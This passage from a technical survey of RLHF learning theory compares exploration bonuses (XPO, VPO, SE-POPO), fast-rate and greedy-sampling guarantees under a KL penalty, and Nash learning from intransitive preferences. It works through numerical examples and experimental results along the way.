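up to a constant factor. To reach a gap of ε, XPO therefore needs a number of comparisons proportional to C_cov · log|Π| / ε², apart from further logarithms and the factors that depend on the reward range.

Π is the class of policies the learner searches, such as all language models with a given architecture, and |Π| is its size. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. The theorem assumes that Π contains π* (policy realizability) and that |log(π(a|x)/reference(a|x))| ≤ V_max/β for every policy π in Π and every answer a (bounded density ratios). R_max is the range of the rewards, and V_max is about as large as R_max for Gibbs policies.

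C_cov, the coverability of the policy class Π, measures how well a single distribution over answers, chosen with knowledge of Π, can cover all of its policies. Each answer has a ratio, which is the highest probability that any policy in Π gives it divided by its probability under the chosen distribution. C_cov is the largest of these ratios when the distribution is chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible. For a single prompt, it equals the sum, over all answers, of the highest probability that any policy in Π gives each answer.

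In the two-answer example, one policy nearly always gives A and the other nearly always gives B, so C_cov is about 2. An even mixture of A and B would cover both policies well. The reference policy covers the best policy very badly because, at β = 0.01, answer A is about 268,000 times as likely under the best policy as under the reference policy. Coverability only requires that a good dataset could exist, even if sampling from the reference policy wouldn't produce one, and the learner doesn't need to know the ideal distribution.

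The bound improves on Online DPO because it doesn't depend explicitly on the penalty strength β, but the improvement begins only at very small β. In the two-answer example with V_max = R_max = 1, a target gap of 1/8, δ = 0.05 and a hidden constant of 1, the theorem's bound for XPO is about 240 million comparisons. Online DPO can need more than that once β falls below about 0.006. At β = 0.01, the theorem alone doesn't establish an advantage, even though XPO solves this example almost immediately.

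The size of C_cov for a language model is unknown. It can't exceed e^(V_max/β) or the number of possible answers, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰ for answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. C_cov would come close to that number if Π contained, for every possible answer, a policy that nearly always gave it. It is small only when the policies in Π overlap heavily. Xie and colleagues point out that correlated or highly random policies do, and they prove a version of the theorem that replaces C_cov with a more refined quantity, which is of order d when rewards are linear in d features. They do not estimate either quantity for an actual language model.

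### Optimism and prediction error in the proof

The proof splits the shortfall of any policy π into two parts. Let e(a) = β log(π(a|x)/reference(a|x)) − r(x, a) be the error of the policy's implicit reward, up to the offset. Then

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E_ref[log π − log π*] + ( E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ),

where E_π averages over answers from π and E_ref over answers from the reference policy. To check the identity, we can expand the right-hand side. The terms with log π under the reference policy cancel, and what remains is the value of the best policy minus the value of π.

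The first part measures a lack of optimism, because it is large when π gives the reference answers much more probability than the best policy does. The second part measures the implicit reward's error in comparing the policy's own answers with reference answers. For the learner stuck at the reference policy in the two-answer example, the first part is 0.01 × 37.5 = 0.375, the entire shortfall, and the second is zero, so better predictions on the pairs it sees cannot help it.

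XPO's loss controls both the optimism term and the prediction error. The best policy π* is one of the candidates, and both terms are zero for it. The policy that XPO chooses must score at least as well as π* on the observed data, so the two terms together can't be large, apart from statistical error. This bounds the prediction error on past pairs, but the learner needs accurate predictions for its new policy's answers. Coverability relates the two errors, as the determinant did for linear rewards. If C_cov is small, a new policy can't often put a lot of probability on answers that were rare in all earlier rounds. The argument adds up errors from every round against one reward function r, so the judge has to apply the same r throughout.

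The argument also relies on the learner finding the exact minimum of the XPO loss in every round. Earlier optimistic algorithms of similar generality required intractable constrained optimisation, whereas developers can train a network on the XPO loss by ordinary gradient descent. But the added term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policy classes, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also where exploration is most needed according to Proposition 2.1.

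### Two closely related bonuses

Two other groups proposed nearly the same bonus in May 2024. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), favour reward functions under which the best policy has a high value. Comparisons don't determine the reward's offset, so a learner could inflate this value by adding a constant to every reward. VPO prevents this by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed calibration policy. The bonus then lowers the probability of the calibration policy's answers, and it matches XPO's term when the calibration policy is the reference policy. VPO's regret bound for linear rewards grows as √T but includes the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the length of the weight vector. At C = 1 and β = 0.01 this factor is about 2 × 10⁴⁴, so the bound doesn't rule out the exponential delay of Proposition 2.1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues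 (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM), add a similar optimism term to the reward fit. They report consistent improvements on two models but, according to Xie and colleagues, give no sample-complexity guarantee.

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove that adding the theoretical form of the value bonus to the reward fit under a KL penalty leaves the set of resulting policies unchanged. The result applies to a bonus without a calibration constraint, which a learner can increase by shifting all the rewards for a prompt. However, they show that the losses the three methods use in practice do favour rarely sampled answers, and they derive these losses as special cases of a more general bonus.

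### When one answer nearly always wins

The factor e^(2R_max) in XPO's guarantee is a serious limitation. The number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, which is about 55 for a reward range of 1 but 485 million for a range of 5. Wide ranges occur naturally, for example when a question has one correct solution and the judge almost always recognises it. Chen and colleagues' polynomial bound shows that exponential dependence on the reward range is not intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, although Xie and colleagues had considered it so.

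They trace the exponential factor to the conversion of win probabilities into rewards, which also produced the factor 1/γ in Xiong and colleagues' bound. Dividing a small error in a win probability by the slope of the logistic curve gives the resulting error in reward:

| Reward difference between the two answers | Slope of the logistic curve | Reward error from a probability error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
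| 0 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22 |

The last entry is a linear approximation, but it shows that the label has become almost useless for measuring the reward.

The opponent determines which row applies. Against a reference answer with reward 0, the learner needs thousands of labels to tell a reward of 5 from a reward of 6. Against an opponent with reward 5, a few dozen are enough. XPO's theorem uses reference answers as opponents, so Chen and colleagues' objection to Xiong and colleagues also applies to XPO.

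Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, updates the opponent in about R_max stages. Within each stage, the bonus favours reward functions under which the learner's policy would often beat the opponent. The learner can therefore explore in terms of win probabilities, and its regret measured in those terms grows only as √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the KL penalty.

The proof then considers two cases. If the policy's answer has a reward at most 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability, a factor that grows linearly with the reward range. If the answer's reward is more than 1 above the opponent's, this factor may still be large, but the policy has improved on the opponent by more than 1. Such improvements can continue for only about R_max stages before the policy approaches the best answer.

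For example, suppose the best answer scores 10 points higher than the opponent's and beats it 99.995% of the time. To come within five percentage points of this win rate, a stage must find an answer that wins about 95% of the time, which requires a score 2.9 points higher than the opponent's. The learner can do this without precise estimates at the far end of the logistic curve. The next stage then starts against the stronger opponent.

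Together, these stages produce the factor R_max⁷ in the bound. The bound also requires the best policy to have a moderate KL divergence from the reference policy, because the regret in each stage includes β times this divergence in every round. The theorem therefore lets β shrink faster than 1/√T.

### What happened when researchers trained with the bonus

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, using the prompts, preference model and iterative DPO pipeline of Dong and colleagues. They ran both XPO and plain DPO for three rounds at β = 0.1. The first two columns give length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

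| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.7 | 20.1 | 72.1 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.7 | 23.2 | 75.5 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO scored 2.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points higher on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues caution that runs with different random seeds can differ by three or four points, so these differences may be due to chance. They also compared XPO with the final model of Dong and colleagues, who generated eight answers per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and labelled the best and worst. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2, 23.1 on Arena-Hard and 78.6 on GSM8K.

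Later comparisons by other groups also found small differences between DPO and XPO after three rounds:

| Source | Model and measure | DPO | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 38.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.28 | 8.21 |
| Li, Oh and Li | Mistral-7B, win rate against the starting model | 78.4% | 79.7% |
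| Li, Oh and Li | Llama-3-8B, win rate against the starting model | 73.1% | 72.4% |

XPO was ahead in three of the five rows. SE-POPO did slightly better than XPO in Chen and colleagues' tests, scoring 73.3% on held-out prompts, 40.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.39 on MT-Bench. VPO's results were similarly close to DPO's. Cen and colleagues report that after three rounds on a seven-billion-parameter model, VPO scored 22.15 and DPO 22.19 on AlpacaEval 2, while VPO led 7.61 to 7.46 on MT-Bench.

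Even a reliable gain would not show that the bonus made the model explore. Chen and colleagues note that lowering the probability of earlier answers also pushes a model towards longer ones. In their experiment, the average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 was 2,257 for DPO and 2,346 for XPO. The AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length, but a win rate from a reward model may not do so.

The version of XPO that Xie and colleagues trained also differs from the one in Theorem 3.1. It drew both answers from the current policy and applied the bonus to them. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both answers this way can prevent adequate exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. They set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last round used the ordinary DPO loss and the bonus could influence the final model only through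 the first two rounds.

In the theorem, exploration follows from the assumptions: if the learner minimises the loss exactly and the class has low coverability, the learner must eventually find nearly optimal answers. For a trained model, researchers have to check whether it gives answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. Li, Oh and Li checked this for three bonuses of their own. In the last round, the models trained with these bonuses gave more such answers than the DPO model did. The variety of wording hardly changed, as the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 for DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 for the three bonuses.

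Another of their experiments comes closer to the situation in Proposition 2.1. They took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, leaving problems for which correct answers were rare under the reference policy. They trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, with a program checking correctness in place of a preference judge. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts at a new problem succeeded. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, DPO reached 57.8% and the three bonuses reached 64.6% to 65.8%. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DPO reached 23.2% and the bonuses 28.2% to 29.5%. These gains are larger than those on general chat prompts, as we would expect if exploration matters most when good answers are rare. Li, Oh and Li did not include XPO in this comparison.

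## Faster rates and greedy sampling under a strong KL penalty

The guarantees of Xiong and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues both require on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. This is the same rate as learning without a KL penalty, so neither proof shows that the penalty speeds up learning. Several papers since 2024 have proved faster rates under the penalty. Once ε is small, about 1/ε comparisons are enough, and regret grows like log T instead of √T. The same line of work also showed that a learner under a strong penalty needs no exploration bonus. It can use greedy sampling, which means drawing answers from the Gibbs policy for the current reward estimate.

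### Why small errors cost so little

A learner that maximises reward without a penalty picks a single answer, and a small error in its reward estimates can change which one it picks. If two answers differ in reward by 0.1 and the estimated difference is wrong by slightly more than that, the learner can pick the worse answer and lose 0.1. An error ten times smaller can only reverse the order of answers whose rewards are ten times closer, so the worst possible loss also falls tenfold, which makes it linear in the error.

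With the penalty, the best policy changes smoothly with the reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, an even reference policy and β = 1, the best policy gives A 62.2% of the time. A learner that overestimates the reward difference by 0.1 gives A 64.6% of the time and loses 0.0012. If it overestimates the difference by 0.01, a tenth as much, it loses 0.000012, about a hundredth as much.

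This happens because the value is flat near its maximum. A policy π falls short of the best policy by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). Suppose π is the Gibbs policy for an estimated reward, and let Δ be the error of that estimate for each answer. The log-probabilities of π and π* then differ by Δ/β, apart from a constant. For small errors the KL divergence is about half the variance of Δ/β, which gives

J(π*) − J(π) ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β).

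With n labels, the squared error typically shrinks like 1/n, so the error shrinks like 1/√n. Reducing the loss below ε therefore takes about 1/ε² labels if the loss is linear in the error, and about 1/(βε) if it is quadratic.

In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) used this fact to prove the first 1/ε rate for the KL-regularised contextual bandit. They trace the slower rate to a step in earlier proofs that bounds the shortfall by 2C times the average absolute error on reference answers, where C is the largest ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. This step leads to a sample requirement of C²/ε².

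Part of the improvement comes from how theorists measure success. Earlier work analysed training with a KL penalty but measured the result by reward alone. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that 1/ε² remains the best possible rate by that measure, and that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on the penalised objective may do poorly on ordinary regret.

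### A lower bound and a two-batch algorithm

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/ε rate. For any β below 1/4 and any ε below 1/256, there is a problem on which every algorithm needs at least the smaller of

log N / (βε) and log N / ε²

labels, up to a constant. N is the number of candidate reward functions, counted at resolution ε. The bound holds for numerical ratings and for comparisons. The two expressions are equal at ε = β, so the fast rate only begins when the target gap is smaller than the penalty strength. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, 1/(βε) is 10,000 and 1/ε² is a million.

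Their algorithm reaches the fast rate with two batches of data. The learner first collects m labels on answers from the reference policy, fits a reward and computes its Gibbs policy. It then collects n labels on answers from this intermediate policy, refits the reward to both batches and returns the new Gibbs policy. The batch sizes are of order

m = D²/β² and n = 1/(βε),

each multiplied by log(N/δ) and, for comparisons, by e^B, where B is the largest possible reward.

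D² measures how well the reference policy covers the answers. For two candidate reward functions, we divide their squared disagreement about one answer by their average squared disagreement over answers drawn from the reference policy. D² is the largest such ratio over all pairs of reward functions and all answers. For linear rewards with d features, a well-spread reference policy can lower D² to about d.

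The first batch only has to reduce the reward error to β or less for every answer. The Gibbs formula divides rewards by β, so errors of this size change the probabilities by at most a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The intermediate policy therefore covers every policy that is relevant in the second batch. Given this coverage, the second batch achieves the faster rate because the loss is quadratic in the reward error.

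Coverage therefore adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each batch needs 10,000 labels, ignoring the common factors. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a coverage condition based on probability ratios, under which the number of labels needed is C/(βε), or a million for C = 100 and the same β and ε.

Rare answers can make D² very large. Suppose two candidates disagree only about an answer that the reference policy gives once in 268,000 draws, as in Xie and colleagues' two-answer example at β = 0.01. For ratings, D² is then at least 268,000. The two-batch algorithm doesn't explore, so it relies on the reference policy to give all the relevant answers often enough.

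### Logarithmic regret and the eluder dimension

A 2025 paper by an overlapping team, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed this coverage condition. Its learner gets a numerical rating for one answer per round, adds an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward and uses the Gibbs policy for the sum. According to Wang and colleagues, the regret is of order

(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ),

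where d_E is the eluder dimension of the class of candidate reward functions.

The eluder dimension extends the count of surprises in Xiong and colleagues' proof to rewards that need not be linear. For a new prompt x and answer a, the uncertainty U is the largest value, over all pairs of candidates R₁ and R₂, of

|R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a)| / √(λ + sum of (R₁(xᵢ, aᵢ) − R₂(xᵢ, aᵢ))² over past rounds i),

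where λ is a small positive constant. U is large when two candidates that agree on all the past data disagree about the new answer. The eluder dimension is the largest total of min(1, U²) that any sequence of T prompts and answers can produce. For K unrelated answers to a single prompt, it is of order K log T.

Some classes have a huge eluder dimension even though log N is small. For example, suppose one prompt has a million possible answers, of which exactly one has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are a million candidate reward functions, one for each possible good answer, so log N is only about 14. But the learner finds out almost nothing about the other answers by trying one, so the eluder dimension is about a million and the bound is useless until the learner has had millions of rounds.

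The stronger the KL penalty, the less a learner loses by failing to find the good answer. A uniform reference policy falls short of the best policy by less than a millionth at β = 1, by 0.002 at β = 0.1 and by 0.31 at β = 0.05. Under a strong penalty, even the best policy almost never gives the good answer, so a bound that counts the samples needed to find it is far too pessimistic.

### Greedy sampling with a reference answer

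In October 2025, Wu and colleagues proved that an algorithm with no bonus achieves logarithmic regret when learning from comparisons. The algorithm is essentially Xiong and colleagues' hybrid algorithm without the offline dataset, so each comparison pairs an answer from the greedy policy with one from the reference policy.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues bound the regret by e^(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ), up to a constant. Their main theorem omits some of the dependence on β, and when Wang and colleagues traced that dependence through the proof, they found a factor of (1/β) · e^(2/β). Greedy sampling therefore avoids a demanding computation that optimism requires, but its guarantee is worse by a factor exponential in 1/β.

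The proof works because a Gibbs policy always stays random. Under the KL penalty, every policy the learner might use gives each answer at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the reference policy does, which is 37% as often at β = 1. The reference policy's variety therefore provides enough exploration, whereas a greedy learner in an ordinary bandit problem can settle on one answer and never try another.

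By the same reasoning, a strong penalty makes the online rounds less important. Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy learner with a fixed dataset of reference answers needs on the order of (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log(N/δ) / ε comparisons. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies this requirement by about 660 million.

### The proof without the eluder dimension

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension from the bound for greedy sampling. Their proof is short, and it is simplest when the feedback is a rating. In round t, the learner draws one answer a to a prompt x from its current policy π_t and observes a random rating between 0 and 1 whose mean is the true reward R*(x, a). It then uses least squares to choose the best fit to all the ratings so far from N candidate functions, which include R*.

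The proof begins by bounding the loss in one round by a squared error. Let R̂ be the estimate behind π_t, let Δ = R̂ − R*, and consider the blended rewards R* + γΔ for γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the Gibbs policy is the best policy and the loss is zero. As γ increases, the loss grows at a rate of (γ/β) · Var(Δ), where the variance is over answers from the Gibbs policy for the blend. By the mean value theorem, the loss at γ = 1 equals this rate at some intermediate γ. Since γ is at most 1 and a variance is at most the mean square,

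J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ (1/β) · S_t,

where S_t is the average of Δ² over answers from that intermediate Gibbs policy.

The learner has never sampled from the intermediate policy, so the next step is to bound S_t with data from earlier policies. For any candidate R, define its excess error in a round as its squared prediction error minus that of R*. On average the excess error equals (R − R*)², and its variance is at most four times this average. A candidate far from R* therefore accumulates excess error, and Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound for data collected adaptively, limits how well chance can hide it. The least-squares estimate has a total excess error of at most zero because R* was also available. Applying the inequality to all N candidates and all rounds together gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

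sum over i < t of E_{π_i}[(R̂ − R*)²] ≤ 72 · log(2NT³/δ).

The sum has t − 1 terms, but the right-hand side stays the same as t grows, so the squared error averaged over the past policies is at most 72 · log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1). This step pools ratings from every round, so R* must be the same throughout.

To carry this bound over to the intermediate policy, Wang and colleagues compare Gibbs policies directly. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the exponentials in two Gibbs formulas differ by a factor of at most e^(1/β), and so do the normalising constants. No answer can then be more than e^(2/β) times as likely under one Gibbs policy as under another. It follows that

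S_t ≤ 72 · e^(2/β) · log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).

Finally, the proof adds up the rounds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1) is at most 1 + log T, and in the first round S_t is at most 1. The total regret is therefore at most

1/β + (72/β) · e^(2/β) · (1 + log T) · log(2NT³/δ).

The eluder dimension does not appear because the proof uses only the average error over a policy's answers, and all Gibbs policies spread their probability in roughly the same way when β is large. The proof therefore does not require a measure of how much can be learned about a particular new answer from past data.

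The constants are still large. A learner that returns the reference policy in every round has regret of at most T/8 at β = 1. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound for greedy sampling falls below T/8 only after about 4.4 million rounds. At β = 0.1, the bound falls below T only after about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ rounds, and T is itself more than the largest regret the reference policy could have.

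### What changes for comparisons

Comparisons don't determine the reward's offset, so Wang and colleagues choose the offset that makes the average error over reference answers zero. The loss in one round is then at most 1/β times the squared error in the reward difference between an answer from the intermediate policy and one from the reference policy.

The learner now fits its reward by maximum likelihood, which controls errors in win probabilities. The pooled squared error is at most 6 · log(2NT³/δ). Converting errors in win probabilities into errors in reward differences multiplies this bound by 4e². The constant 72 becomes 24e², or about 177, and the example at β = 1 now needs about 12 million comparisons instead of 4.4 million ratings. For rewards with a range wider than 1, the conversion factor grows exponentially with the range, as in the earlier theorems.

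Drawing the second answer from the reference policy keeps the exponential factor at e^(2/β), because only the first answer comes from a changing policy. If both answers came from the current policy, as in most iterative DPO experiments, the same argument would give e^(3/β).

Wang and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that keeps the greedy policy for the first answer but chooses the second to make the comparison as uncertain as possible. Its regret is of order d_E/β or √(d_E · T), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. This removes the exponential factor, but the regret again depends on the eluder dimension, d_E. To choose the second answer, the learner has to search all possible answers, which is impractical for a language model.

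### Is exploration necessary?

The guarantee for greedy sampling contains an exponential factor and is useful only when that factor is small. It therefore does not contradict Xie and colleagues' counterexample, in which a learner without deliberate exploration can remain stuck for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. The table shows the factor and how large the eluder dimension would have to be for the greedy bound to beat the optimistic one after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

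| Penalty strength β | e^(2/β) | Eluder dimension needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 503 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 203,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁹ |

The eluder dimension can't exceed the number of rounds, because each round adds at most 1 to it. After 10,000 rounds, the greedy bound can therefore be better at β = 1 or 0.5, but not at 0.2 or 0.1. At β = 0.1, it can't be better before about 11 billion rounds.

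The sampling rules also differ, since Xie and colleagues' Online DPO draws both answers from the current policy, but this does not explain the counterexample. The learner there starts at the reference policy, so both rules draw the same answers until the rare one appears. If ties again go to the reference policy, Wu and colleagues' algorithm gets stuck for just as long. This partly answers their open question of whether the exponential factor is necessary. Greedy sampling can't avoid such a factor entirely, but the delay in the counterexample grows only like e^(1/(8β)), and the true dependence could be much milder than e^(2/β).

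The greedy guarantee is probably useless for language-model training. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy can reach the KL divergence of 25 that Xiong and colleagues mention only if β is at most 0.04, which makes e^(2/β) at least 5 × 10²¹. If rewards can differ by 5, rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 turns a β of 0.1 into 0.02.

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on a small synthetic problem with rating feedback. It had three prompts, three answers and five candidate reward functions. They ran greedy sampling and the optimistic algorithm for 5,000 rounds at each of ten penalty strengths, from β = 2 down to β = 0.0005, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret under strong and moderate penalties. As the penalty weakened, it tended to stay on worse answers, and the optimistic algorithm eventually had lower regret. This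 agrees with the theory, but a problem with nine prompt-answer pairs can't show how well greedy sampling performs with a rich class of reward functions.

An earlier simulation by Wu and colleagues gave a slightly different result. It used comparisons, six possible answers, linear rewards and β = 1. Greedy sampling and optimism had similar regret curves, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. The size of the bonus may explain why the two studies differ. Wu and colleagues multiplied the uncertainty by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the formula in Wang and colleagues' analysis would multiply it by about 15 in Wang's test problem (at δ = 0.05). If Wang and colleagues used that formula in the test, their optimistic learner explored far more than it needed to.

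### How much regret is unavoidable

Ji and colleagues come close to settling the question of the best possible regret in the simplest case, a single prompt with K possible answers and numerical ratings. They prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order

K · log T / β

on some problem, unless the penalty is very weak. The earlier lower bound on regret did not grow with T, so it left open whether regret could stop growing altogether.

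An optimistic algorithm nearly achieves this. For each answer, it takes the average rating so far and adds a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/n), where n is the number of times it has tried the answer. It clips the result to [0, 1] and samples from the corresponding Gibbs policy. Its regret is of order K · log²T / β. The general bound based on the eluder dimension would give K² instead of K, because the eluder dimension and log N both grow with the number of answers.

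When β falls below about √(K/T), the penalty hardly matters and the regret is of order √(KT), as in an ordinary bandit problem. With ten answers and a million rounds, this threshold is about 0.003. The threshold shrinks as T grows, so a long enough run reaches the logarithmic regime for any fixed β. The exponential factor in the greedy bound therefore comes from the lack of exploration, not from the problem itself.

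The lower bound also applies to multi-step problems, such as conversations with several turns, because a bandit problem is the special case with one step. Much less is known about the best possible rate for multi-step problems. Ji and colleagues credit Tiapkin and colleagues with the first fast rate under a KL penalty, in 2023, for problems with S states, K actions and H steps. The sample complexity in that result is of order H⁵S²K/(βε). Ji and colleagues note that no prior result matches the known lower bounds in every parameter. Wu and colleagues leave the extension of greedy sampling to several steps for future work.

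### Judging only the top-ranked answer

KL-regularised regret counts every error in the policy's probabilities, including errors on answers that are not the best. In some applications only the first choice matters, for example when a reward model selects one of several candidate answers. Kang (2026) studies this case in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* by measuring temperature-zero regret, which is the reward lost by always taking the answer that the fitted reward model ranks highest.

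By this measure, greedy learning is much faster. Kang proves that the total regret of greedy online RLHF stays below a constant however long training continues. With a fixed dataset of reference answers, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons are enough to reach a loss of ε. These results don't conflict with the lower bound of Ji and colleagues, because that bound concerns the whole policy.

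His main assumption is that, under every candidate reward function, the best answer to each prompt beats all others by at least a fixed gap. Once the estimate is accurate enough to rank the best answer first, the remaining errors do no harm, and the probability that the estimate is less accurate than this falls exponentially as data accumulate.

The constant in the online result can be very large. Kang's learner draws both answers from its current policy. For pairwise comparisons, his bound contains the factor e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 1, the factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5.5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. The offline result has no such factor because all the data come from the reference policy.

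Learning was far quicker in Kang's simulations, which reuse Wu and colleagues' setting with six answers. At β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the loss from the top-ranked answer was close to zero well before round 100, and the total loss stopped growing. In the offline test, with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.875 against 0.656, on a logarithmic scale). But Kang searched for a test problem with a clear best answer and accepted the 47th candidate, in which the best answer led by at least 0.27 for every prompt. He also acknowledges that the class of rewards he fitted violates the gap assumption, because it includes a reward function that ranks all answers equally.

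The gap assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. Changing one word of the best answer often gives another answer of almost the same quality, and the assumption requires a gap between these two. Kang suggests applying it only to differences that users would notice. Choosing the slightly worse of two near-equivalent answers loses little reward, but his theorems, as stated, do not cover that case.

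## Guarantees without a reward function or with a wrong one

The theorems so far assume that a hidden reward determines every verdict and that the learner's candidates include the true reward. Theorists have weakened these assumptions separately. One line of work drops the reward and learns a win probability for every pair of answers. Its guarantees match the earlier rates, first 1/ε² and later logarithmic regret. Another line keeps the reward but lets every candidate be wrong by up to ζ, which makes its regret bound grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

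### A cycle that no reward can represent

Bradley-Terry preferences are transitive. If the judge usually prefers A to B and B to C, it must also usually prefer A to C. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a group can violate this even when each member ranks the answers consistently. Suppose three people rank three answers as follows:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
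|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

A judge picked at random from the three prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3 and C to A with probability 2/3. A reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Any choice of rewards therefore puts at least one of these three probabilities at 1/2 or less. That is an error of at least 1/6, and more data cannot remove it.

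The best-fitting reward also depends on which answers the learner compares. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward reproduces each answer's average win rate against the policy that supplied the answers. If that policy gives all three answers equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If it gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C scores 0.48 above A and B 0.48 below it. The reward model predicts that C beats B 72% of the time, although B actually beats C 67% of the time.

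If training now moves the policy towards C and the learner refits the reward only to the new answers, the reward model ranks B highest. After the next round, it ranks A highest. These changes come from the mix of pairs, although someone looking only at the reward model could mistake them for changes in the judges' preferences. A model that takes both answers as input avoids this problem because, with enough data, it learns the same win probability for a pair regardless of which policy produced it.

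It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. Ye, Xiong and colleagues, who proved the first online guarantee for this setting, cite psychological studies of intransitive choice and note that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly. The 70% figure is weak evidence, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1, even the true Bradley-Terry model can't predict more than 73% of labels. Ye, Xiong and colleagues also trained a reward model and a pairwise model on the same data, both starting from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The pairwise model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons and the reward model on 87.8%, but they were within two points on chat and safety. The advantage on reasoning may come simply from the pairwise model reading two solutions side by side.

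### A game between two policies

Without a reward, we can still judge a policy by which other policies it beats. Let P(x, a, a′) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers answer a to answer a′ for prompt x, and let P(π ≻ π′) be its average when a comes from π and a′ from π′. Munos and colleagues define a game in which one player picks π to maximise, and the other picks π′ to minimise,

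J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β · KL(π ‖ reference) + β · KL(π′ ‖ reference).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. This game provably has exactly one. Because the game is symmetric, both players use the same policy π* at the equilibrium, and the game's value is 1/2. Once the penalties are counted, π* at least ties with every opponent.

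The equilibrium has a familiar form:

π*(a|x) = reference(a|x) · exp(P(a ≻ π* | x)/β) / Z(x).

The answer's win rate against π* takes the place of its reward. Since π* appears on both sides, the formula doesn't give the policy directly, and the learner has to solve for it. In the three-answer cycle, an even reference policy is its own equilibrium. If the reference policy gives A 80% of the time and β is 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 63%, C 30% and B 7%. The Gibbs policy for the reward fitted to reference answers would instead give C 94% of the time, and B beats C two times out of three. (The two penalties are not quite equivalent, because fitted rewards are log-odds and win rates are probabilities.)

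The equilibrium is also less sensitive to who the judges are. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of nearly equal size have conflicting preferences. When one group grows from just under a third of the population to just over, an unpenalised reward maximiser switches from always giving one answer to always giving another. In the unpenalised equilibrium, no answer's probability changes by more than the group's share did.

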